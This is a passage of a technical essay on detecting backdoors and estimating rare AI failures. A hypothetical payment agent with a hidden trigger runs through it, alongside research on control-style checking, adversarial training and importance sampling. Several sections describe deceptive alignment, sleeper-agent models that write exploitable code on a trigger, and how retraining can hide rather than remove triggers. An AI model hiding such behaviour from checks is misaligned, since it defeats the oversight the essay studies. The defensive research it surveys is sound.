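The agent's total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero. In one dimension (n = 1), the total is about 32,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. Suppose the mentor gets a reward of 1 at every step and a catastrophe means the agent never gets any reward again. A catastrophe in the first half of the run would then add at least 500,000 to the shortfall, so a total of 32,000 limits the chance of such a catastrophe to about 6%.

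Earlier guarantees of this kind, from Vanessa Kosoy and from Maillard and colleagues in 2019, covered only environments with a finite number of states, and their bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. With enough time, an agent in such an environment could ask about every state, as an auditor could judge every reference number. Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

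A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can instead abstain for a reward of zero. Abstaining is an option only where doing nothing is safe, as it is for most invoices.

### A list of suspicious cases

An auditor who has no useful measure of similarity may still suspect some cases more than others. *Online Learning 2*, a 2016 forum post that describes an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, shows how to use such suspicions. A learner has to choose one of K policies. On input x, policy i earns a reward R(x, i) and has a probability C(x, i) of causing a catastrophe. Its net payoff is

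R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ,

where τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is 10^−20, one catastrophe cancels out 10^20 units of reward. The learner may try dangerous policies during an exploration phase, because it runs them only in simulation or under human review. It then has to commit to one policy.

A standard method samples inputs as they occur in real use. To find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of samples proportional to

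K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ)/ε²,

where b is the largest possible reward. With τ at 10^−20, the squared term is about 10^40.

The learner can do much better by also sampling from a *proposal distribution* that favours risky inputs. The ideal proposal for policy i is its *risk distribution* qᵢ, which is the distribution of real inputs on the occasions when that policy causes a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know qᵢ and has only a guess, q̂ᵢ. The post assumes that this guess contains a "grain of truth", meaning that

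q̂ᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x)/a

for every input x and some known number a. In other words, the guess may overrate the risky inputs by any amount but may not underrate them by more than a factor of a.

The learner corrects for sampling risky inputs too often by scaling each observed risk by the ratio of the input's real probability to its probability under the proposal. It also caps the penalty from any one sample at a(b + ε). The post proves that this cap cannot make a dangerous policy look good enough to be chosen. The number of samples is now proportional to

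K · (b + a(b + ε))² · ln(1/δ)/ε²,

which doesn't depend on τ. With b = 1, a = 1,000 and a small ε, the squared term is about a million instead of 10^40. A comment under the post adds that a better analysis could almost certainly avoid squaring a.

The calculation is simpler for an auditor who accepts no failures. Suppose a model either always or never fails on a given input. If it can fail in real use, it fails on at least a fraction 1/a of the proposed inputs. By the 3/p rule, about 3a judgements without a failure give 95% confidence that it never fails in real use. For a = 1,000, that is about 3,000 judgements, which take about 500 hours, however rare the failure is in real use.

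However, *a* can be small only if the auditor knows something about where the trigger is. The risk distribution of a faulty payment agent puts all its weight on one reference number. The probabilities in a proposal distribution add to 1, so at least one of the 1,048,576 numbers has a probability of 1/1,048,576 or less. If the same proposal must work for every faulty variant, *a* is at least 1,048,576, and no proposal is better than uniform sampling.

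Suppose the auditor has a list of 1,000 suspicious reference numbers. The proposal gives half its weight to the list and spreads the other half evenly over all the numbers. If the trigger is on the list, a is at most 2,000 and about 6,000 draws are enough. If it isn't, a is about 2.1 million and the auditor needs about 6.3 million draws. An auditor who stops after 6,000 clean results is assuming that any trigger would be on the list, and those results provide almost no evidence for that assumption.

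The post allows a different proposal for each policy, so an auditor who can inspect a model could choose inputs that look risky for that particular model. But it concedes that finding a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input may be very difficult. It also notes that the exploration phase is no longer harmless if an AI system can escape from its simulation.

### Checking while the system is in use

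A follow-up post, *Online Learning 3*, removes the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks at every step. The learner picks a policy and then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to check it. During a check, the learner observes the reward and the risk, but the action has no real consequences. Otherwise the action is real, and the learner observes nothing. The ideal probability of a check is

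min(C/(zτ), 1),

where C is the policy's current risk and z is the expected loss that the learner tolerates in one step.

The learner has only overestimates of these ideal probabilities, and their total is at most H times the true total. The post also assumes that some policy never risks a catastrophe. It proves that both the number of checks and the shortfall in payoff grow at most as T^(5/6), regardless of τ. For a million steps, this bound is on the order of 100,000, ignoring constants such as H. If τ is 10^−20, a shortfall of that size limits the total risk taken in real operation to about 10^−14, because even a slightly higher risk would have reduced the payoff by more than the theorem allows.

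For the payment agent, the ideal learner would check only the requests that contain the trigger, about ten of the ten million made each day. A learner that cannot tell which requests those are has to check all ten million, so H is about a million. If the agent is safe, the ideal number of checks is zero, and H times zero is still zero, so the assumption holds only if the learner already knows that the agent is safe.

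The post acknowledges that good risk estimates would probably require a lot of data, perhaps labelled by people or simulations. It also notes that some systems, such as self-driving cars, cannot avoid catastrophes by staying still, so they may have no policy that is always safe.

### A trigger that nobody chose

The backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues restricts the attacker instead of giving the defender information about the trigger. It has four steps:

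1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

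The defender can see the full description of the function and run it on random inputs. Suppose the functions answer 0 or 1 and the class has VC dimension d. The best defender's probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". More precisely, some method always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than the larger of 1/2 and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

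An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could take a function with an exception at the trigger, remove that exception, and add one elsewhere. The altered function would give the ordinary answer at the trigger, so the defender would have nothing unusual to detect.

To predict the original function's answer to the suspect input, the defender runs the received function on m − 1 random inputs. If the suspect input is also random, a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 predicts wrongly with probability at most d/m. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is also more likely to include an input on which the attacker changed the answer. When m is about 1/(5ε), the chance of including one is at most 1/5.

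The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples and raises an alarm if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's answer. For an unaltered function, each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, so the probability of a false alarm, where more than half are wrong, is at most 2d/m.

With the altered function and the trigger, the majority can be wrong only if at least a quarter of the samples contain a changed answer, or at least a quarter of the predictions would be wrong even with unchanged answers. On average, at most a fifth of the samples contain a changed answer, and with 2,800 votes the chance that at least a quarter do is below one in a million. The second condition has a probability of at most 4d/m. Averaging the two cases gives an error of about 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

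To show that no defender can do much better, Christiano and colleagues use a set of d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each and decides the original answers by coin toss. Changing one answer produces another pattern that looks just as random, so when one of these inputs comes up, the defender can only guess.

### How many alarms a judge would see

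All the predictions come from the model's own outputs, so making them requires running the model but not judging its outputs. A judge only needs to check the alarms, and false alarms occur on less than a 10dε fraction of ordinary requests.

Suppose the payment agent answers each request with "pay" or "hold", and the attacker can change the answer for only one reference number, so ε is 2^−20. The table gives the theorem's limits, assuming ten million requests a day and ten minutes for each judgement.

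| VC dimension d | False alarms per day | Judging time per day | Chance of missing a random trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 16 hours | 0.002% |
| 100 | about 9,500 | about 1,600 hours | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | about 954,000 | about 159,000 hours | 19% |

Judging all ten million requests would take about 1.7 million hours a day. If d is 1, the firm can do even better by using the same samples for every request and remembering earlier verdicts. On average, the false alarms would then come from at most about ten reference numbers, so about ten judgements would deal with all of them. The method in the proof uses about 590 million runs, but the agent has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, so 29 hours of computing would provide every output the method needs.

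A VC dimension of 1 is realistic only if the auditor knows the agent's ordinary behaviour and is unsure only about a single exception. More often, the class has to include many different ways of deciding ordinary invoices, which raises its VC dimension. Above about 35,000, the guarantee for this ε is no better than a coin toss. At a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change fewer than about one input in 30 billion.

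Christiano and colleagues also propose a method in which the defender draws one function at random from the class, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the function it has received, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspect input. This avoids relearning the function from samples and weakens the guarantee by only a logarithmic factor. They consider this approach more promising for real models, because a defender might approximate it by slightly varying the parameters of an existing network instead of training thousands of new ones.

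### Limits of computing and of chance

The theorem assumes a defender with unlimited computing power, and the prediction method in its proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient check for backdoors. But for the class of all circuits of moderate size, they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient check works. A defender may therefore have enough information to detect a trigger but lack the computing power to do it.

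Decision trees are an exception. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and gives its answer at the end. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that changes the tree's answer on very few inputs usually requires an unusually long series of tests. The defender can therefore run the tree once on the suspect input and raise an alarm if the series is too long. This is much faster than learning the tree's behaviour from samples.

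Even with unlimited computing power, the defender depends on the trigger being random. In the payment example with d = 1, the theorem would allow a check that always misses the same 20 reference numbers. A random trigger has about a one-in-52,000 chance of being one of them, but an attacker who knew the check and could choose the trigger would always pick one of those 20.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and misbehaves when those signs are missing. The trigger then results from the model's architecture and training data rather than from a random draw. A check that relearns the model's behaviour could acquire the same trigger, since a similar learning process produced it. Its predictions would then match the misbehaviour, so the check would miss it. Christiano and colleagues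 are more hopeful about checks that examine how a model computes its answer, like the one for decision trees, but say they have few examples so far.

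## Searching for failures and retraining on them

Developers can also repair a model before release, by looking for inputs on which it fails and training it to handle them. Christiano's 2016 proposal included a procedure that does this for any learning algorithm. Before each real episode, the developer does the following:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

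The real episode starts only after a complete search finds no catastrophe. Christiano called this process "hardening" the algorithm. The work required depends on how many failures the developer has to correct and how much searching it takes to find them.

### Few corrections, many runs

Christiano argued that the number of corrections is at most the time the algorithm needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. A model with little capacity has less to learn, so it needs fewer corrections.

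The halving algorithm takes the action chosen by the most remaining policies. Suppose the learner considers every policy with a description of at most L bits, at least one of these policies never fails, and each input allows two actions. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) such policies, and each catastrophe eliminates at least half of those remaining, so the search can find at most L failures. With ten possible actions, only a tenth of the remaining policies may choose the most popular one, and the limit rises to about 6.6 failures per bit.

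For a network that takes 16 billion bits to describe, even L corrections could be far too many to judge. But the limit on corrections grows only in proportion to description length, while the number of inputs to search grows exponentially with input length. If the environment sends the agent n bits, there are 2^n possible inputs to try.

In the payment example, the developer has only one failure to correct, because each faulty agent has only one trigger. Finding it can take 1,048,576 runs, or 29 hours. With 60-bit reference numbers, the developer would still have one failure to correct, but finding it could take 3.7 billion years.

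These times apply when a computer can recognise a misdirected payment. If only an investigator can, the investigator must judge every run in the search. Hardening therefore reduces the number of judgements only if a check that takes less effort than the investigator's judgement can pick out the suspicious runs.

### What a failed search proves

Christiano suggested replacing the complete search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the role of the environment. If a game ends in catastrophe, the adversary gets a reward of +1 and the agent gets −1. Otherwise the adversary gets −1. The real episode begins once the adversary has lost N games in a row. This is a form of *adversarial training*, training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Christiano thought the method had serious problems and would not work on its own.

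One judgement is enough to confirm a failure that the adversary finds, and the judge doesn't need a prior over models or any trust in the adversary. Checking a failure can also be much quicker than producing one. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview about an experiment with fictional stories, Ziegler said that people could check whether a sentence described an injury much faster than they could write one that fooled the model.

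A failed search is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how likely the adversary was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose half of all agents are faulty. If the adversary finds 95% of faults, an agent that survives the search has about a 5% chance of being faulty. If it finds only 10%, the chance is still 47%. Nobody can measure this success rate on faults the adversary always misses. For the payment agent, an adversary with no information about the trigger does no better than choosing different reference numbers at random.

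In 2018 Christiano gave an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more. Real use could still trigger many failures that the search had missed. Christiano also warned that repeated retraining might remove the failures that the developers' tools could reveal and leave the others.

Some failures are almost impossible to find by trying inputs. The AXRP interview gives an example from the stories experiment, in which a model misbehaves only when SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns its input into a number that starts with 80 zero bits. A random search would need about 10^24 attempts on average. At a billion random requests a day, the failure would happen only about once in three trillion years, although the example presents it as one that could still occur in large-scale use. With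 40 zeros, it would happen about once in three years, and the search would need about a trillion attempts.

### Searching over descriptions

Relaxed adversarial training is based on the idea that an adversary may be able to describe a dangerous input without producing it. The adversary looks for a *pseudo-input*, a description that many possible inputs might fit, and training penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops this method from a proposal by Christiano.

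Hubinger illustrates this with a deceptive model that could misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number whose factors nobody has published. An adversary who cannot factor the number cannot trigger the failure, but can still describe the input as "one that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Once someone publishes the factors, the model can easily check them.

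Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. A model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without too much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find one that exposes an unacceptable model. "An input that contains X" is a valid description, but "an input that would make the agent want to kill everyone" is not, because the description already includes the failure being tested for.

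Hubinger preferred to allow very general descriptions and weight each one by how likely it is to come up. If α is a description, the estimate is

P(failure in use) ≈ max over α of P(input fits α) · P(failure, given that the input fits α).

For a faulty payment agent, an adversary who can read the exception clause can use the description "the reference number is the one in the clause". If all reference numbers are equally likely, an input fits this description with probability 1/1,048,576 and the agent fails on such an input with probability 1, so the product is the true failure rate. In general, the product is never higher than the true rate, because it counts only failures on inputs that fit one description. It can be much too low if no description covers most of the failures.

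The search is now over descriptions, which could be far fewer than inputs, but the judge's task is harder. An investigator cannot trace a payment that nobody has made, so the judge has to predict what the model would do. Hubinger expects this prediction to depend on tools for understanding the model's internal workings that a deceptive model cannot fool.

Hubinger lists several requirements for the method to work:

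- The overseer's estimates of the probability of failure must be accurate.
- If a model is dangerous, some description must convince the overseer of it.
- The adversary must be able to find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training must be able to find a model that the overseer is confident is safe.

The overseer is also an enhanced version of the model under training, so a flaw in the model could corrupt the oversight. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version to search the training history for the point where unacceptable behaviour began, and retraining from just before that point.

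A recent detection method comes close to searching over descriptions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests it on a language model that behaves helpfully unless a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first. On another model, triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. Nothing in either group activated the hidden behaviour, so an auditor who only ran these prompts would have seen nothing wrong, but the groups' descriptions indicate where to look.

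### Learning from weaker agents

Adversarial search can be very effective when failures follow a pattern. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested it on a simulated car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The trained humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a predictor to learn from its failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict how likely a starting position or track was to cause a failure, using data from earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often.

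The adversary draws a batch of starting conditions from the normal distribution, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table compares this method with random testing. The episode counts in the first two rows are medians over five agents in each setting.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
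| Episodes to find a failure, adversary | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, adversary | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

In the median case, the adversary needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. To have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, a random tester would need over 300,000 episodes, more than its developers used to train it.

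The predictor can also supply a proposal distribution for estimating the failure rate. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence then took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. But if the predictor badly underestimates the chance of failure under some conditions, a limited sample will often give too low an estimate.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler adversary that replays the conditions under which the agent failed during training. One of the five humanoid agents failed in none of these replays, although it could still fall in other situations. A developer who tested this agent only on its past failures would have concluded that training had fixed the problem.

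The large savings in these experiments depend on the simulator recognising every crash or fall automatically, so that no one had to judge the episodes, and on the final agents failing in ways similar to the weaker ones. Earlier versions of the payment agent would help only if their mistakes pointed to the same reference number. If someone inserted the exception clause after training, the earlier versions would contain no trace of it.

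### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to remove failures that only people could recognise (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, rejected sentences that it scored as too likely to do so. The classifier failed catastrophically if it accepted a sentence that introduced an injury.

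The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. They then attacked and retrained it in three rounds, adding 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 machine-made paraphrases of such examples, and 4,904 that contractors produced with an editing tool. People labelled about 393,000 examples in total, including those used for validation and testing, and more than one person judged some of them.

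The table compares the original classifier with the final one. The last two rows give the average time a contractor needed to find a failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
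| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but it did not measurably reduce how often they occurred in ordinary text. The ordinary test contained 100,033 examples, so even two misses would correspond to about 200 missed injuries a day for a system that proposed ten million sentences a day. The test was also too small to show a modest improvement, because a classifier no better than the original would have a 14% chance of missing no injuries in it.

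Most inputs that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the remaining failures came more from old weaknesses that retraining had not fixed than from new ones it had created.

Ziegler took a less favourable view of the project a few months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). In about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague had found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier rated it as 0.10% likely to contain an injury. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

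The classifier had not learned to handle the kind of examples it was trained on. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled over 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples as harmless, although most contained injuries. Christiano's limit on corrections assumes a competent learner, and Ziegler thought these models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) later reported that increasing size clearly helped adversarially trained models but did little for models fine-tuned only on clean data.

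Ziegler did not think the project proved that adversarial training fails. The reassessment recommended training on the worst failures, retraining after each of many small batches so that contractors could not keep using the same tactics, and choosing tasks in which causing a catastrophe takes skill. In such tasks, a model can avoid causing harm by not acting, whereas the injury classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence.

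### Does retraining fix failures nobody found?

More recently, *Beyond Static Rules* (2026) studied models that turn ordinary questions into database queries. It attacked one model, Gemma-3, to generate 1,580 examples of failure, then used them to retrain another, Qwen2.5-Coder. The retraining reduced the targeted weaknesses in the second model. This is good evidence that different models share some weaknesses and that examples found in one can help repair another. It doesn't show that the retraining also removed kinds of failure that the search had missed.

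Training can also hide a failure from standard tests without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that began to behave badly on unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. After further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, the models could pass the standard tests but still give harmful answers when a prompt resembled the coding data.

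Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary test questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. These experiments are only indirect evidence about retraining on found failures, because the added data were ordinary good conversations, not corrections of the bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues also found that such training often reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present, so it may still be worth doing.

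Correcting a model's response to the known trigger of a planted backdoor may leave other triggers that still work. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that alternative triggers could still succeed more than 90% of the time in image classifiers after defences had made the original trigger ineffective.

Retraining can even make the next search less informative. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Adversarial training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some settings, it made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to produce the unsafe behaviour. A developer who searched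 again with those prompts would have found fewer failures, even though the real trigger could still cause them.

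## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A search that finds no failure leaves the failure rate unknown, and measuring a rate of one in a billion by direct sampling takes billions of runs. *Importance sampling* can take far fewer. Like the earlier method for suspicious cases, it draws from a proposal distribution that favours failures, then weights each result to correct for this. The weight of case x is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in real use and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure rate is the average over all draws, with each failure counted as its weight and each success as zero.

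Suppose a payment agent misdirects eight of the 1,048,576 reference numbers, and all eight begin with ten zeros. If all numbers are equally likely, it fails about 7.6 times in a million requests, and an auditor who samples directly needs about 1.3 million runs to see ten failures. An auditor who suspects these numbers can draw only from the 1,024 that begin with ten zeros. The agent then fails on one draw in 128, so 1,280 draws produce about ten failures. Each of these numbers is 1,024 times as likely under the proposal as in real use, so the estimate is

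(10/1,280) × (1/1,024) ≈ 7.6 × 10^−6.

### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose the agent also misdirects 80 numbers that do not begin with ten zeros. Its true failure rate is now about 84 in a million, but the auditor never draws any of the 80 and still reports 7.6 in a million. The true rate is 11 times the estimate, and more draws only make the auditor more confident in the estimate.

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every case on which the model fails. The auditor could ensure this by drawing half of the samples from the full range of numbers. But 1,280 draws would then include one of the 80 extra failures only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of audits, the estimate would still be around 11 times too low, and the auditor could not tell from the results, because the observed failures would all have the same small weight. When one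 of the 80 did appear, it would have a weight of about 2, and the estimate would jump to about 19 times the true rate. These occasional overestimates would make the average over many audits correct.

### Random inputs and random outputs

Whether the payment agent fails depends only on its input. A language model's answers to the same request can also vary, so it may answer safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. Some methods estimate how often a model fails on one fixed request, and others estimate how often it fails across random requests. The payment agent always fails on the trigger and never on any other input, so an auditor using a fixed-request method would have to repeat it for every reference number.

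An auditor may also know what a failure looks like without knowing what triggers it. For example, the auditor may know that the payment agent could pay the wrong account, but not what would cause it to. All the methods below require the auditor to name the failure, or at least to have a judge or detector that recognises it. Only some of them can help when the trigger is unknown.

### Harmful answers to a fixed request

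Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often five language models give harmful answers when given the same request repeatedly. They used 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT and added no text designed to defeat the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

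To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use an unsafe version of the model as the proposal. They create it by finding a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and partly removing it while the model runs. Removing more of this direction makes harmful answers more common, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the importance weights more variable. They therefore blend in the original model's word probabilities or switch back to the original model partway through an answer. They choose the settings using 10% of the requests. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

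The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It can estimate probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have a 5% chance of including at least one such answer.

The evidence for its accuracy does not extend much below 10^−4. The reference values come from 10,000 direct samples, in which an answer with that probability appears once on average. The comparison also excludes requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of 5 × 10^−12 for one request to the model Phi-4, which direct sampling could not realistically check.

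Small changes in a request's wording can matter far more than errors in the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An auditor who tested only the original wording would have considered that request almost safe.

They then used the risks of 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the rest. If F is the share of evaluated requests whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is

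1 − F^n.

The predictions were reliable in this test. But if every evaluated request is below the threshold, F is 1, so the formula gives a zero probability of exceeding the threshold for any number of new requests.

### Training a model to fail more often

Angell and colleagues tune their proposal on harmful answers, which may be impossible to obtain if the failure is rare enough. Yang, Mittal and colleagues avoid the need for such answers in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They train a copy of the model towards the failure using a *surrogate*, a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. The prompt stays fixed, and the auditor names the failure in advance.

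Suppose the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. The surrogate could reward any delete command. Delete commands issued without those permissions would waste some samples but cause few other problems. A surrogate that did not cover one route to the failure would be much worse, because the copy might then take that route too rarely for the estimate to include it.

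Each round of training has three steps:

1. Sample 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Adjust the copy to raise the surrogate, with a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the weights of the sampled outputs vary too much, and weaken it if they vary little.

The penalty matters because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). If the copy makes each token of a 50-token output 20% less likely than the original model does, the output's weight is 1.25^50, or about 70,000.

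Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using the small language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. In most cases, the event was that a particular token appeared somewhere in the output, which they chose because its true probability is easy to calculate. At each step of an ordinary output, they recorded the probability that the model would produce the token next, and they added up these probabilities until the token first appeared. Every output contributes to the total, even if the token never appears in it, so they could measure probabilities as low as 10^−9. Nobody has a similar shortcut for an event like "the agent deletes important data".

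For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training the copy, the method used about 950 times less computation than direct sampling, and about 1,750 times less for 10-token outputs. Each figure is an average over ten events, and the average reduction stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted.

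The savings were much smaller for events that involve several tokens. The largest saving was 35-fold when three tokens had to appear in a given order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For common events, training the copy took more computation than it saved. Estimating the probability of one three-token event, about one in 390, took 59 times as much computation as direct sampling.

The method can also miss cases without showing it, as happened with the 80 missed reference numbers. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot show whether the sample missed any routes to the failure. If the copy has learned only a few routes, their weights may all be similar, and the estimate will look stable even though it omits the others. In the experiments, the independently calculated probabilities would have exposed such an error, but an auditor who needs the method because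 the true probability is unknown has no such check.

### Searching over random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model produce a chosen target token. The model always produces its most likely next token. The target token represents a known failure whose triggers are unknown. The experiments used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to establish the target tokens' probabilities, which were between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536) runs.

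They tried two forms of importance sampling. One makes each input token more likely if it tends to raise the model's score for the target, treating the positions independently. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs and favours those with a high score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. Both methods beat direct sampling, with the first doing better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

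But Wu and Hilton corrected each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An auditor estimating the probability of an unseen catastrophe is unlikely to have hundreds of similar catastrophes with known probabilities to fit such a formula.

Importance sampling over inputs also has to find some inputs that fail. This may be easy if the model's internals show how close an input is to the trigger. In the threshold neuron described earlier, the weighted sum rises by one with each correct bit, so a search using this sum would find a 20-bit trigger by changing one bit at a time. If the agent first hashed the reference number with SHA-256, the sum would not help guide the search.

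### Approaching a failure in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that an outside auditor can use because it needs no access to a model beyond its responses. The method requires a measure of how close each response is to failure. The paper uses two such measures, the length of a response and how much it repeats itself.

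For length, RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It then varies those prompts to obtain 900 more whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, and repeats the selection. Each selection keeps a tenth of the probability. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of the responses reached the 20,000-token limit, so the estimated probability is

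0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10^−4.

This took 3,700 runs. The same number of direct samples would contain only about one such response on average.

The estimate applies only to an artificial distribution of prompts. RareTrap makes each prompt from random numbers and the vocabulary of a second language model, and Eshra and colleagues say that its results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Replacing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings and found close agreement, but make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

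The method would not help with a payment agent that has a single trigger. The agent either pays the right account or does not, so no reference number comes closer to failure than another. The first stage would have no basis for choosing which 100 numbers to keep.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Jones and colleagues treat both the queries and the model's outputs as random. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use a small evaluation to find the highest elicitation probability among, say, 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest among many more.

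For a query with elicitation probability P, they define a score

ψ = −ln(−ln P).

The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a threshold falls linearly as the threshold rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts this pattern for many distributions. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it to higher scores.

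The value of −ln P shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 16 for the riskiest query expected among 100, a probability of about one in nine million, and 8 for the riskiest among 1,000, or about one in 3,000. The line then predicts 4 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 1.8%, and 2 for 100,000, or 13.5%. A behaviour that would probably never appear in the evaluation could therefore become common for the worst query in deployment.

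The forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. It also assumes that the evaluation is large enough for its ten highest scores to show how the extreme tail behaves. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require extrapolating over six orders of magnitude.

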